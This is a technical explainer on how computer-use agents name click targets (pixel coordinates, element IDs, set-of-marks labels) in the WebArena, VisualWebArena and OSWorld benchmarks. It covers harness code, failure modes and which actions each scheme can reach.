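# Coordinate clicks, element IDs and set-of-marks labels in WebArena, VisualWebArena and OSWorld

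## The three benchmarks and the three ways to name a target

A computer-use agent is a program in which a language model operates a website or a desktop on a person's behalf. The person types a request, such as an order for a fax machine, and the agent carries it out by clicking, typing and scrolling. At almost every step, the agent must identify the button, link or field it will act on. Three common ways to do this are to give a position on the screen in pixels, the number beside the element in a text listing of the page, or the number of a label on the screenshot.

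WebArena, VisualWebArena and OSWorld are benchmarks that test such agents on fixed sets of automatically graded tasks. They do not all use the same pointing method, so a score on any of them reflects the method the agent had to use as well as how well it planned.

### Tasks, checkers and human scores

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a forum modelled on Reddit, a GitLab site for software projects, and a shop's administration panel. It also includes a map and an offline Wikipedia. Its 812 tasks were created by filling in 241 templates. If a task asks for information, such as when the user last bought shampoo, the checker compares the agent's reply with a reference answer by exact match, by looking for required phrases, or by asking GPT-4 whether the two mean the same. If a task requires an action, a program inspects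 the site. For example, when the task is to ask a forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program fetches the latest post and tests whether it is in the New York forum and contains the right words.

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo et al., 2024) keeps WebArena's shop and forum, adds a site for classified ads, and introduces 910 new tasks that an agent cannot solve well without looking at images. A typical task asks for a green polo shirt when no text on the page gives the colour. About a quarter of the requests include an image. The benchmark therefore adds some visual checks for scoring the tasks. One asks a vision model a question about a product photo, and another measures how closely two images match.

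*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a whole Ubuntu desktop in a virtual machine rather than just a browser. The desktop includes Chrome, the LibreOffice programs, the image editor GIMP, an email client, a media player and a code editor. Of the 369 tasks, 101 involve several applications. The benchmark has 134 evaluation functions, which check results by, for example, opening the finished spreadsheet or reading the browser's cookies to see whether Amazon's are gone. Some award partial credit.

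The success rate is the share of tasks whose final state or answer passes the checker. The checkers don't evaluate how the agent named a button, so an agent that chose the right button but missed it and never recovered scores zero on the task, the same as an agent that never understood the request.

People did well on all three benchmarks, though they were tested in different ways. Five computer science graduate students completed 78.24% of a WebArena sample with one task from each of 170 templates. Seven college students completed 88.70% of 230 VisualWebArena tasks. On OSWorld, computer science students who did not already know the software attempted every task between them and completed 72.36%. These figures do not rank the benchmarks by difficulty to the nearest point, since Xie and colleagues' own annotators completed 88% of 100 WebArena tasks, about ten points above the figure Zhou and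 colleagues report. Koh and colleagues mention failures from misread requests and from long searches that people abandoned, but none from missed buttons.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The harness, the software between the model and the computer, shows the agent the request, an observation of the current screen and some record of what has happened so far. The agent replies with an action, and the harness executes it and takes a new observation. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. Zhou and colleagues allowed 30 steps per task in WebArena, and Xie and colleagues allowed 15 in OSWorld.

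Zhou and colleagues write the environment as a tuple ⟨S, A, O, T⟩, where S is the set of possible states, A the possible actions, O the possible observations, and T: S × A → S a transition function that maps a state and an action to the next state. At step t the agent picks an action a_t from A, given the request, the current observation o_t, and its past actions and observations. The websites determine S and T, but whoever designs the harness largely chooses A and O, so the same website can be used with quite different sets of actions and observations.

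An action usually combines a verb, such as click, hover, type or drag, with a target, which is the thing acted on. Some actions, such as going back a page or opening a new tab, need no target, while a drag needs two points. In *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), a study of desktop and browser agents, a drag takes one pair of coordinates for the start and another for the end. An agent's grounding scheme is the way it names its target. The locating step turns a decision such as "click Add to Cart" into a specific number or position. Planning comes before that step and is much the same under any scheme.

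### One button, three names

Take the "Add to Cart" button on a shop page.

The browser holds the page as a Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of every element on it, including many that users never notice. From the DOM it can derive an accessibility tree, a smaller tree for screen readers and other assistive technology, in which each element has a role (button, link, text box), a name and properties such as whether it can take keyboard focus. WebArena's harness puts a number, the element ID, in front of each element in the accessibility tree. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the listing contains the entry `[1582] Add to Cart`, and the agent writes `click [1582]`.

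The number applies only to the current listing. In the sample page in the prompt, which offers a refurbished HP fax machine, "Add to Cart" is 1757. The agent has to find the right line and copy its number. This design is old by the field's standards, but the web agent in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) still clicks by element ID.

With set-of-marks, or SoM, the number appears on the screenshot. Koh and colleagues run a script that finds every element a user can interact with, draws its bounding box (the rectangle it occupies on the screen) and prints a number, the element's mark, next to it. Their prompt contains the same fax machine, and here "Add to Cart" is 33, so the agent writes `click [33]`. The command has the same form as before, but the agent can now find the number by looking at the button.

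A coordinate action doesn't use a list. The agent writes `click(x, y)`, where x and y are the distances in pixels from the left and top edges. If the button's bounding box runs from x = 600 to 680 and from y = 400 to 424, `click(640, 412)` hits the centre and `click(605, 402)` also works, but `click(640, 430)` lands just below the button and either does nothing or does something else. *Guides That Cause Actions* (2026), a study of web agents, prompts the model to aim for the centre of the element, which leaves the most room for error on every side.

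Systems measure coordinates from different frames of reference. The web agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) measures from the top-left corner of the viewport, the currently visible part of the page. If the user has scrolled down 600 pixels, a button 1,000 pixels from the top of the page has a y of 400. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) uses a grid from 0 to 999 in both directions instead of pixels, so (500, 500) is roughly the middle of any screen, whatever its resolution.

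The viewport also matters for the numbered schemes, because a harness can limit its list to the elements currently visible. For most of their models, Koh and colleagues used a viewport of 1280 by 2048 pixels, which is much taller than a normal monitor and shows more of each page at once. OSWorld's default is an ordinary 1920 by 1080 desktop.

### What the agent sees and how it names things

The benchmarks' own baseline agents do not always answer in element IDs when given a text listing, or in coordinates when given a screenshot.

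| Baseline agent | What it sees | How it names a target |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Accessibility tree | Element ID |
| VisualWebArena, text-only | Accessibility tree, in some runs with image captions | Element ID |
| VisualWebArena, multimodal | Screenshot, captions, accessibility tree | Element ID |
| VisualWebArena, SoM | Marked screenshot, captions, text list of the elements | Mark |
| OSWorld, tree only | Accessibility tree with positions and sizes | Coordinates |
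| OSWorld, screenshot only | Screenshot | Coordinates |
| OSWorld, both | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Coordinates |
| OSWorld, SoM | Marked screenshot, text list of the elements | Mark |

The OSWorld agent that receives only the accessibility tree must give coordinates without seeing the screen. It can do so because the listing that Xie and colleagues provide includes each element's position and size. For the button above, the model can start from the corner at (600, 400), add half the width and half the height, and get (640, 412). This arithmetic on numbers in a text is a very different task from locating a button visually, although the resulting action is the same.

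Both SoM agents get the screenshot and a text list that pairs each number with the element's type and wording. A model that is poor at reading small labels on a crowded screenshot can rely on the list instead, working much like a WebArena agent.

OSWorld's screenshot-only agent and its agent with both inputs name targets in the same way, so any difference between their scores is due to the extra information. Several things change between the agent with both inputs and the SoM agent: the screenshot gains boxes and numbers, the text loses positions and sizes, and the agent no longer gives coordinates. We cannot tell which of these changes caused a difference in score. The problem is milder in VisualWebArena, where the multimodal and SoM agents both answer with a number, but the screenshot, the text listing and the source of that number all change. Most published comparisons of grounding schemes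 also change several things at once.

A benchmark can change what the agent sees without changing how it names a target. In *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for web agents, the visual tasks add a screenshot whose marks carry the same numbers as the text listing, but the set of actions is the same as in the text tasks. The *NorthCUA* web agent instead accepts either an element reference or a pair of coordinates, so the model can choose between them at each step.

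### Choosing from a list and landing in a region

Zhou and colleagues observe that element IDs turn the selection of an element into "an n-way classification problem". The agent chooses among the n entries in a listing, and usually one of them is right. With coordinates, the agent produces two numbers instead of choosing from a list, and the click succeeds if the point falls anywhere inside the target's bounding box. The box contains many adjacent points, all of them correct, but far more points lie outside it.

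In a made-up but realistic example, a page has 130 marks and the screen is 1440 by 900 pixels. An agent that picks a mark at random is right 1 time in 130, or 0.77% of the time. A random click hits a button of 80 by 24 pixels 0.15% of the time, about a fifth as often, because the button covers 1,920 of the screen's 1,296,000 pixels. The two chances are equal for a target of roughly 100 by 100 pixels, and for a large product photo the random click does better. Switching to a coarser grid, such as the one from 0 to 999, makes almost no difference because the button still covers the same share of the screen.

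The number of options doesn't measure how hard the choice is, because real models don't choose at random. A model that finds the words "Add to Cart" beside a number has little left to do, however many other entries there are. A model with enough training in pointing at screens may find it just as easy to click a clearly visible button. Which scheme is easier seems to vary with the model. *MAG* (2026) ran the same 174 web tasks with marks and with coordinates, and some models did far better with one scheme, while others showed no clear difference between the two.

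The claim by Zhou and colleagues that IDs remove any need for disambiguation also needs some qualification. An ID identifies the element the harness should act on, but it does not help the agent decide which element it wants, and a results page with a dozen products may well have a dozen buttons that all read "Add to Cart". The numbered schemes also number different things. The WebArena and VisualWebArena samples for the fax machine page each have five numbered entries, but WebArena's listing numbers the price, $279.49, which is plain text, and leaves out the product photo. VisualWebArena's SoM list numbers the photo and includes the price without a number, because it is not clickable.

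Coordinates and element IDs also lead to different mistakes. A coordinate that is ten pixels off may still land on the button, and if it misses, it will often hit blank space. A wrong ID always refers to some other element, and the number doesn't indicate how harmless that element is. In WebArena's fax machine listing, for example, the entry after "Add to Cart" is "Add to Wish List".

Koh and colleagues said they preferred IDs to coordinates because many of the best models at the time had not been explicitly trained to pick out elements at a fine scale, and because IDs let them focus the benchmark on "high level reasoning rather than low-level control". The choice was reasonable for a benchmark about visual understanding in 2024, but it spares the agent most of the work of aiming a click, which OSWorld's coordinate agents have to do themselves.

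## How each benchmark turns a named target into a click

The harness has to translate a command such as `click [1582]` into an event that the browser accepts. In all three benchmarks, a click ends up as a mouse click at a pixel position. Depending on the benchmark and setting, either a few lines of code look up that position or the language model has to produce it.

### From an element ID to a point in WebArena

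WebArena controls its browser through Playwright, a browser automation library. For each observation, the harness fetches the page's accessibility tree and then the bounding box of each element, one at a time. It goes through the tree from the top, taking each element before the elements inside it, and writes the numbered list that the model receives. The harness also records each ID's bounding box but doesn't pass the boxes to the model.

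Zhou and colleagues say only that the harness generates the IDs while going through the DOM or the accessibility tree. In public copies of the code, the two modes number elements differently. With the accessibility tree, the ID is a number the browser has already assigned, which is why the IDs in the fax machine listing jump from 1749 to 1757. With the DOM, the harness numbers the elements itself, so the ID is the element's position in the current list.

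The harness drops images, lists, paragraphs and several kinds of container from the listing if they have neither a name nor any properties, but keeps whatever is inside them. A second pass deletes plain text whose words already appear in one of the three preceding lines, because a button labelled "Add to Cart" would otherwise often come with an extra line for its own label. Both passes shorten the listing, but the first can also remove a product photo and its ID if the photo has no alternative text (the description that a screen reader speaks).

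Zhou and colleagues also provide an option to list only what is inside the viewport, so that the text fits into a model's limited context. WebArena's sample code turns it on and sets the viewport to 1280 by 720 pixels. The option also leaves out elements that the mouse can't reach without scrolling. Playwright's *Mouse* documentation gives positions in CSS pixels, the units in which a web page is laid out, measured from the top-left corner of the viewport. The mouse can't reach an element 1,500 pixels down the page until the agent scrolls, but a listing of the whole page would still include its ID.

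Suppose "Add to Cart" has the ID 1582 and the same bounding box as in the earlier example. The model writes `click [1582]`. The harness reads the number, finds the stored box and calculates its centre, (640, 412). The code expresses this point as a share of the viewport, here 0.5 of the width and about 0.572 of the height, then converts it back to pixels. Playwright moves the pointer there and presses and releases the mouse button. The page receives the same event as if the model had written `click(640, 412)`.

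The other commands that take an ID work in much the same way. A hover moves the pointer to the element's centre without pressing. To type, the model gives the field's ID and the text in one command. In an example from Zhou and colleagues' prompt, `type [164] [restaurants near ABC] [1]` fills in the map's search box. The final 1 makes the harness press Enter afterwards, which is also the default. The single command replaces the click, typing and key press a person would use.

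WebArena also allows (x, y) coordinates in place of an ID, so that agents with other kinds of input can use the same environment. The baseline agents' prompts offer `click`, `hover` and `type` only with an ID, so all the agent scores in the WebArena paper come from agents that used IDs. The coordinate option could still be tested, since a WebArena prompt file has separate fields for the observation and the type of action.

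BrowserGym's *Action space* documentation, which describes another harness for web agents, has IDs with a letter in front, as in `click('a46')`.

### How VisualWebArena draws its marks

Koh and colleagues took the idea for their marks from Set-of-Marks prompting, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023 to help vision models refer to parts of an image. With an ordinary photograph, another program first has to choose which regions to number. A web page is easier to mark because the browser already records every element and its position.

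VisualWebArena's JavaScript marking script finds interactive elements by matching the page's markup against a list of patterns. These cover elements including links, buttons, form fields and those with a declared role like checkbox or tab. The browser supplies a bounding box for each match.

The boxes come from the browser rather than from image recognition, so they will usually be in the right place. The script is more likely to miss an element altogether. A programmer can make any part of a page clickable by attaching a function to it, and if the markup doesn't indicate this, none of the patterns will match. As a result, a button that is obvious to a person may have no mark.

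Koh and colleagues generate the captions with BLIP-2, a separate image captioning model, which they run on every image on the page and on the images that come with a request. They also tried LLaVA, a larger model, with GPT-3.5 as the agent and found little difference, so they kept BLIP-2, which needs less memory. In the accessibility-tree settings, each caption goes into the tree as the image's alternative text. This also gives the image a name, so it keeps its line and ID in the listing, where WebArena's rules may drop an image without a name.

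The multimodal agent that works with the accessibility tree sees an unmarked screenshot, so it has to match what it sees to a line of text. On a page with twenty small photos in a grid, it may see that the right one is the third in the second row. But the listing doesn't contain positions, so the agent has to find the photo by its caption or guess from the order of the lines. Matching by caption is hard if several captions read "a red car parked on a street". An SoM agent can read the number off the photo. Koh and colleagues suspect that this is why marks helped their strongest model most on sites with many small pictures close together.

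VisualWebArena is built on WebArena's framework and handles a mark the same way WebArena handles an element ID. The harness looks up the box for `[33]`, calculates its centre and clicks there. The model looks at an image instead of a text list of elements, but it still doesn't have to work out the coordinates.

### Python code on OSWorld's desktop

Agents in OSWorld answer with Python code such as `pyautogui.click(340, 540)`, which uses pyautogui, a library that moves the mouse and presses keys. The harness passes the code as a string to the virtual machine, which runs it. The desktop then sends the click to whatever is at that point, which may be a web page, a spreadsheet cell or the edge of a window.

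An OSWorld agent can make errors that a WebArena agent can't. Its code has to be valid Python, so a missing bracket can make a correctly chosen action fail. `write('text')` types wherever the text cursor is rather than in a named field, so the agent has to click into the field first. If that click misses, the text may go into another field or nowhere. But an agent can also combine several actions in one answer and even put them in a loop. Three special answers, WAIT, DONE and FAIL, let it pause, declare the task finished or declare it infeasible.

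OSWorld uses the same code to move the mouse in all four of its input settings, but the agent gets the target position from a source that depends on the setting.

With only a screenshot, the model receives an image of the whole desktop, including the mouse pointer, and has to estimate the target's position from it without a list of elements to check against.

In OSWorld's accessibility-tree-only setting, the model gets no screenshot. On Ubuntu the tree comes from AT-SPI, the system's interface for assistive technology, and covers the open applications rather than a single web page. The raw tree is a long XML document, which the harness filters and converts into a table with one row per element, giving its type, name, text, position and size. The position is the element's top-left corner, so the model has to work out the centre. For a Save button with position (300, 520) and size (80, 40),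 the correct click is `pyautogui.click(340, 540)`.

The arithmetic is easy, but a model that has found the right row can still get it wrong in several ways. If it copies the position without adding anything, it clicks at (300, 520), the corner of the button, which may not respond. If it adds the whole width and height instead of half, it clicks at (380, 560), just past the opposite corner. If it mistakes the size for a second corner and averages the two, it clicks at (190, 280), far from the button.

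With both the screenshot and the tree, the model can use either to locate a target, or use one to check the other. It can find the Save button in the screenshot and then read the button's position from the tree. It can also click on something that appears only in the screenshot, such as a face in a photo it is editing. Xie and colleagues caution that such extra information can also misguide an agent, and that its effect varies between models.

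In OSWorld's SoM setting, the boxes come from the filtered accessibility tree rather than from a JavaScript search, as in VisualWebArena. If Save has the mark 7, the model writes `pyautogui.click(tag_7)`. Before the code runs, the harness, rather than the model, calculates the centre of the box, (340, 540), and assigns it to `tag_7`. The line then works like any other pyautogui click.

OSWorld's SoM prompt also permits raw coordinates when no mark fits or the model judges that it can give a precise position. An agent may therefore use marks for most of a task and coordinates for the rest. VisualWebArena's SoM agent has to name a mark, so two results labelled "SoM" can come from agents with different options when a mark is missing.

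### Two meanings of "accessibility tree"

In WebArena, an "accessibility tree" agent chooses an element's ID, and a Python function in the harness computes the element's centre from its position and size, which the model never sees. In OSWorld, the harness prints each element's position and size in the table, and an "accessibility tree" agent chooses a row and computes the centre itself.

Clicking is harder in OSWorld in one respect, because the model can choose the right element and still miss it. But the model is also freer to click where it wants, such as near an element's left edge or between two elements, whereas an ID in WebArena always leads to a click at the element's centre.

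The two trees also cover different areas. WebArena's tree covers only the page, and its harness measures positions from the corner of the viewport. OSWorld's tree also includes windows, menus and toolbars, and its positions are measured on the whole screen. If the browser's tabs and address bar take up the top 120 pixels of an OSWorld screen, a button 400 pixels down the viewport is 520 pixels down the screen. A model that uses the viewport position in OSWorld will click 120 pixels too high.

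| Benchmark | Setting | Observation | Target argument | Executed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Baseline | Accessibility tree without positions | Element ID | Mouse click at the centre of the element's box |
| WebArena | Coordinate option, not in the baseline prompts | Any of the available page views | (x, y) | Mouse click at that point |
| VisualWebArena | Accessibility tree, with or without screenshot | Tree without positions, captions in most runs | Element ID | Mouse click at the centre of the element's box |
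| VisualWebArena | SoM | Marked screenshot, text list, captions | Mark | Mouse click at the centre of the marked box |
| OSWorld | Accessibility tree | Table with positions and sizes | (x, y), computed from the table | pyautogui click at that point |
| OSWorld | Screenshot | Full desktop image | (x, y), estimated from the image | pyautogui click at that point |
| OSWorld | Screenshot and tree | Image and table | (x, y), from either source | pyautogui click at that point |
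| OSWorld | SoM | Marked screenshot, text list | Mark, or (x, y) | pyautogui click at the centre of the marked box, or at the given point |

The last column is nearly the same in every row. A reader could not tell from a log of mouse clicks which kind of agent made them, except that an ID agent's clicks would all be well centred on their targets.

### Stale numbers and stale positions

The page can change between the observation and the model's answer. Suppose a banner loads at the top of the shop page in that time and pushes everything else down by 60 pixels. "Add to Cart" now occupies the area from y = 460 to y = 484. The model writes `click [1582]`, which is still the right ID, but WebArena's harness takes the box from its stored record and clicks at (640, 412), where the button used to be. The agent misses as a coordinate agent would, even though it gave an ID. A harness could avoid this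 by getting the box from the browser again just before clicking.

A model may also repeat a number from an earlier page. The IDs in WebArena's accessibility tree have large gaps between them, so there is a fair chance that an old one matches nothing on the new page and the command fails, which alerts the agent or someone reading the log. Set-of-marks labels restart from a low number at each observation, so an old 33 will match some element on almost any busy page, and the harness will click it without an error. The IDs in WebArena's DOM mode have the same weakness, and with the viewport option on, scrolling is enough to renumber them.

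Zhou and colleagues end a run after three invalid actions in a row, or if the agent repeats an action more than three times on the same observation. An agent that keeps clicking an unresponsive button may therefore be stopped long before the 30-step limit.

In OSWorld, a model can answer with a script that opens a menu and then clicks an entry in it. The model has to guess the entry's position, because the menu wasn't open when the harness took the screenshot. The guess may be good if the application is familiar, but if the first click misses, the second still goes ahead and lands on whatever is there. Taking one action at a time takes more steps but lets the model see a new screenshot before the second click.

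### Centres that miss the element

A mouse click goes to whatever is on top at that point. If a cookie notice covers the middle of a button, a click on the button's ID hits the notice. Playwright can also click an element that a program names, and it first checks that nothing else is in the way, but a plain mouse click skips that check. On OSWorld's desktop, another window can cover the target, and Xie and colleagues report that their agents coped badly with windows that appeared unexpectedly.

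The centre of an element's bounding box can also fall outside the element. Suppose a link starts near the end of one line, from x = 900 to x = 1000, and continues on the next, from x = 100 to x = 180. Its bounding box contains both pieces, so it runs from x = 100 to x = 1000. The centre is at x = 550, which is 350 pixels from the nearest word of the link. An ID click always goes to that centre, where neither a person nor a model that chooses coordinates from the screenshot would click.

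For elements at the edge of the viewport, WebArena's code sets a threshold of 0.6, apparently so that the viewport-only list includes an element only if at least 60% of it is visible. This rule would work well for clicking, because every listed element would have more than half its width and height visible, which puts its centre on the screen.

The formula in public copies of the code divides the visible area by the element's width and then multiplies by its height, when it should divide by both. For an element h pixels high with a visible fraction v, the result is v × h² instead of v. A button 24 pixels high therefore gets 576 times the intended value and passes the test even when only about a thousandth of it is visible.

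If such a button starts at y = 710 in a viewport 720 pixels high, the top 10 of its 24 pixels are visible. That is 42%, below the 0.6 threshold, so the harness should leave the button out. But the formula gives 240, so the button stays on the list with its ID. The click lands at the button's centre, y = 722, which is two pixels below the visible page. An agent that correctly chooses this ID gets no response and has to work out that it should scroll first. A coordinate agent looking at the screenshot could have clicked on the visible strip.

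Clicking the centre of a very large element has also caused trouble outside WebArena. Burg (2019), in *Web Automation*, a bug report for the browser engine WebKit, describes wrong centre points for elements larger than the viewport. WebKit calculated the centre from the element's whole box instead of only the part on the screen, which Burg attributed to an apparent omission in the specification for browser automation. The WebKit developers have since fixed the bug.

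### Missing marks and rescaled screenshots

An element that isn't on the list has no ID. Playwright advises people who build agents with its tools to use references from the accessibility tree by default, because they are more reliable than coordinates for most web applications. Its *Keyboard & Mouse* page recommends mouse coordinates for maps and drawing programs, custom controls that the tree doesn't expose, and drags that have to be precise to the pixel. A map is often a single element in the browser, however many streets it shows, so a click by ID can only land in the middle of the map.

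OSWorld builds both its table of elements and its set-of-marks labels from the accessibility tree, so if an application doesn't report the names or positions of its buttons, both will have gaps. An agent given only the tree can't detect what is missing, but a set-of-marks agent can see an unmarked button in the screenshot and click it by giving coordinates, if it can estimate them accurately.

Coordinates can fail when the screenshot is resized, because a position is only correct for an image of a certain size. OSWorld's screenshot and desktop are both 1920 by 1080 pixels, so a model that receives the full-size image can give screen coordinates directly. If someone shrinks the screenshot to 1280 by 720 to save computation, the centre of the Save button, at (340, 540) on the screen, appears at about (227, 360) in the image. The harness then has to multiply the model's coordinates by 1.5. Otherwise,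 even if the model locates the button correctly in the image, the click lands well outside it on the screen, 113 pixels too far to the left and 180 pixels too high.

The conversion also magnifies errors, so a click that is 4 pixels off in the smaller image lands 6 pixels off on the screen. This matters when the target is the thin line between two spreadsheet columns, but hardly matters for a button 40 pixels high.

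WebArena's harness also checks that the ratio of screen pixels to CSS pixels is exactly 1, and stops if it isn't. On many modern displays the ratio is 2 or more. At a ratio of 2, a point at (320, 206) in the page's layout would appear at (640, 412) in a screenshot.

The model doesn't have to convert marks and IDs when the image shrinks, because their numbers stay the same. But the digits get smaller, and on a crowded page the model may not be able to tell 33 from 38. It can then look for the button's wording in the text list, which is the same at any resolution.

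## Which actions each scheme can and cannot reach

An action is reachable if the agent can express it and the harness can carry it out. An agent may know that it needs to right-click a button, for example, but it can't do so if the interface has no right-click command. It also can't click a street corner on a map if it has no way to specify that point as the target.

An agent can use only the verbs its interface offers, and only on targets it can name. Switching from element IDs to coordinates lets it name many more targets but adds no verbs. These two limits are easy to confuse because harnesses that accept coordinates often accept more verbs too.

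In *AssistGUI*, a benchmark for desktop software, Gao (2024) mentions dragging files and drawing masks on video footage as operations beyond the usual clicking and typing. An agent that selects elements by ID needs only a drag command to move a file into a folder, since the file and the folder can both have IDs. A drag command alone wouldn't be enough to draw a mask, because the mask's outline runs through points in the picture that have no IDs.

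### Missing verbs

WebArena has twelve commands. Zhou and colleagues list six for the page itself: click, hover, type, press a key combination, scroll up or down, and do nothing. The other six switch, open and close tabs, go to a web address, and move back and forward through the history. An agent can't right-click, double-click, drag, or hold down a key while clicking.

Xie and colleagues argue that leaving out actions such as right-clicking, or holding Ctrl while clicking to select several items, limits what an agent can learn to do. They direct this criticism at WebArena, VisualWebArena and some earlier web environments.

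The argument holds for any task that requires the missing command. If a file manager offers "Compress" only in its right-click menu, an agent limited to WebArena's commands can't choose it, however much it is trained. It is less clear that this matters for WebArena's own tasks. Shops and forums let users do nearly everything with ordinary clicks, and Xie and colleagues don't name a WebArena task that an agent fails because it can't right-click.

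Switching to coordinates would leave this bound where it is. In WebArena, `click(640, 412)` and `click [1582]` are both ordinary left clicks.

A harness can also add the missing actions for agents that use element IDs. BrowserGym's click command takes an ID and a mouse button, so `click('a46', 'right')` is a right-click. Its double-click command takes an ID, and its drag command takes two, one for the start and one for the end. BrowserGym also has coordinate versions of all three commands, so a designer can choose the actions and the grounding scheme separately.

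OSWorld's set-of-marks agent can use a mark wherever a pyautogui function expects a position. Its prompt includes `pyautogui.dragTo(tag_1, button='left')` as a sample command. To select two files marked 4 and 9, the agent can write `keyDown('ctrl')`, `click(tag_4)`, `click(tag_9)` and `keyUp('ctrl')`.

An OSWorld agent Ctrl-clicks by combining a key press, two clicks and a key release, so even a short list of commands can cover many actions. OSWorld also provides an alternative action set for reinforcement learning, with 13 types of action besides WAIT, FAIL and DONE. That is only one more than WebArena's twelve, but it covers right-clicks and drags, and it allows Ctrl-clicks because it has separate commands for pressing and releasing a key. WebArena's `press` sends a whole key combination at once, so the agent can't click while the key is down.

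Some products tie the available actions to the type of observation. For example, H Company's web agent has visual, multimodal and text modes, each with its own fixed set of actions.

### Targets without a name

Element IDs and marks resolve only to the centres of elements, so an agent that relies on them cannot target any other point inside a large element or anything the program did not report as an element.

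Xie and colleagues write that some OSWorld tasks require coordinate-level operations, which the boxes drawn for set-of-marks can't model. They suggest this as one reason why marks helped less than they had expected, but don't count these tasks.

In one of OSWorld's sample tasks, the user has a picture open in GIMP and wants the agent to select a yellow triangle and move it to the centre. GIMP can report the drawing area as an element, but the triangle is only a group of yellow pixels inside it. Adding more action types wouldn't help an agent that can only refer to the drawing area as a whole. For example, a drag from the drawing area to itself would start and end at the area's centre.

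When a target has no mark, OSWorld's SoM agent can fall back on raw coordinates but VisualWebArena's can't, so the objection applies more to VisualWebArena's agent. Some steps in *MAG* also had targets that matched no mark.

An agent can also use a mark as a reference point for reaching other places on the screen. In one of Xie and colleagues' logs, the agent has to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome and tries to click the "More" button. It clicks the mark on a different button, "Finish update", then moves the pointer 50 pixels left and clicks again. Next, it moves the pointer down 150 pixels to the expected position of the "Settings" entry. Guesses like this often fail, and this one did, but the commands allowed the agent to try.

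Marks give an agent fewer actions to choose from. Koh and colleagues present this as simplifying the model's action space, while Xie and colleagues say it hinders exploration. Their example is a task to turn off the Python plugin's code checking in VS Code. An agent without marks opened the settings file and typed in a line, while an agent with marks searched the settings window for a checkbox and never managed to change it.

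The agent with marks also clicked at raw positions such as (600, 175), and no rule in its prompt kept it from opening the settings file, so this example doesn't show that marks put any action out of reach. The agent chose a worse plan in that run. Marks may have made it favour things it could click, but one pair of runs can't establish that.

Element IDs fail in similar places. Besides maps, drawing programs and custom controls, Playwright's *Vision Mode* documentation recommends coordinates for data points in charts.

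The documentation also gives an example in which the agent requests a text listing of a page, but the listing omits a gear icon. The agent takes a screenshot, sees the gear at about (850, 45) and clicks there. This opens a settings panel, which the listing describes properly, with a reference for the "Display name" field. The agent goes back to using references for the rest of the task.

The gear icon needed only one click by position. But Playwright's tools for AI agents include coordinate commands only if the developer enables the "vision" capability. Without it, an agent could plan the whole task correctly and still fail because it can't click the icon.

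The site's owner could fix the gear icon by labelling it properly. A map is harder to fix, because giving every point on it an ID would be impractical.

Models sometimes use another way to specify a target. Xie and colleagues found that some wrote `pyautogui.locateOnScreen('Apple.png')`, which searches the screen for a match to a saved picture. The agents had no saved pictures, so the prompts tell them not to use such functions. With a library of icons, image matching could be a reasonable way to find a button missing from the accessibility tree.

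### What a text listing reveals

Element lists also give an agent information that a screenshot lacks. With WebArena's viewport limit off, for example, an agent can read parts of the page that a screenshot doesn't show.

This matters for tasks that ask for information. Suppose a user asks when they last bought shampoo, and their order history fills three screens. An agent with screenshots may have to scroll twice and keep track of what it has read, whereas an agent with the full listing can find the order in one observation. The agent with the listing still has to scroll before it can click on an order further down, unless the harness scrolls to the element automatically.

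H Company's text mode divides a long page into chunks, and the agent moves from one chunk to the next instead of scrolling. The company recommends visual mode by default and text mode for tasks that only involve reading.

A listing can also include the name of a button that shows only a picture. The small printer icon in LibreOffice's toolbar appears in the accessibility tree as "Print", so an agent can read the word instead of having to recognise a printer in a few dozen pixels. The advantage could be larger for an obscure icon in GIMP, since even a person may have to hover over it to learn what it does.

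The quality of the names depends on the program's developers. Xie and colleagues warn that nobody can guarantee clear descriptions, although they consider the problem minor in the applications they chose. In an appendix, however, they report low-quality and even misleading boxes in some of their marked screenshots, which they attribute to uneven support from the software.

An accessibility tree can also record states, such as whether a checkbox is ticked. WebArena's listing can include states among an element's properties. OSWorld's full tree records them, but the filtered table that the model receives leaves them out. If a user asks for a setting to be turned off when it is already off, an agent with only the table would click the checkbox and turn the setting on. It can't tell that the setting is off unless the program puts the state into the name or text. An agent with a screenshot could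 see the empty box.

OSWorld's filter removes other useful information. On Ubuntu it keeps only elements that are currently showing, so its table doesn't show the agent what is further down. It generally drops greyed-out buttons too. An agent looking for a disabled "Save" button will find no entry for it and may conclude that the program has no such button.

### Routes that need no target

Some commands work without a target, so they are available under every grounding scheme. WebArena's `goto` opens any web address. In one GitLab task, the user asks to see the merge requests (proposed changes to a project's code) assigned to them. The checker compares the final address with that of the merge-request page filtered by the user's name. An agent that knows GitLab's address format could finish this task with one `goto` command, without clicking.

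The OSWorld agent that couldn't find Chrome's "More" button tried something similar. It opened a new tab and typed the internal address of the search engine settings, which bypassed the menu. It then pressed Tab ten times to try to reach the right entry, and pressed Enter. This failed because it had to guess the number of presses.

Keyboard shortcuts are more reliable when their effect doesn't depend on the layout. Playwright's examples include Escape to close a pop-up and Ctrl+A to select all text. Keys can also move the text cursor to a position between two characters, which can't be specified by an ID.

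To insert the word "not" after the twelfth character of a line, an OSWorld agent can click in the field, press Home, press the right arrow twelve times in a loop and type the word, all in one answer. A WebArena agent could in principle make the same edit with single key presses, but it would probably never finish. Each press is a separate step. The `type` command clicks the middle of the field before it types, which moves the cursor, so the agent would have to enter the word one key at a time. If the listing doesn't show the cursor's position, the arrow presses also count as repeats on an unchanged observation, and the harness ends the run after more than three of those.

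OSWorld also has a terminal, which agents can open with Ctrl+Alt+T. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed a later version of the benchmark with 361 tasks. It estimates that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that in roughly another 30% an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. One such task is to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet range with the value from the cell above. A short script can do this once the agent finds out which file is open.

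One of Epoch AI's reviewers classified all the tasks, and the other checked a random sample, so the percentages involve some judgement. Still, they suggest that an agent that writes code well but clicks inaccurately could do quite well on almost half of OSWorld's tasks. Epoch AI notes that models with tools for running code score considerably higher on the official leaderboard than agents restricted to the graphical interface. Even without such tools, some models install Python packages on their own to edit spreadsheets.

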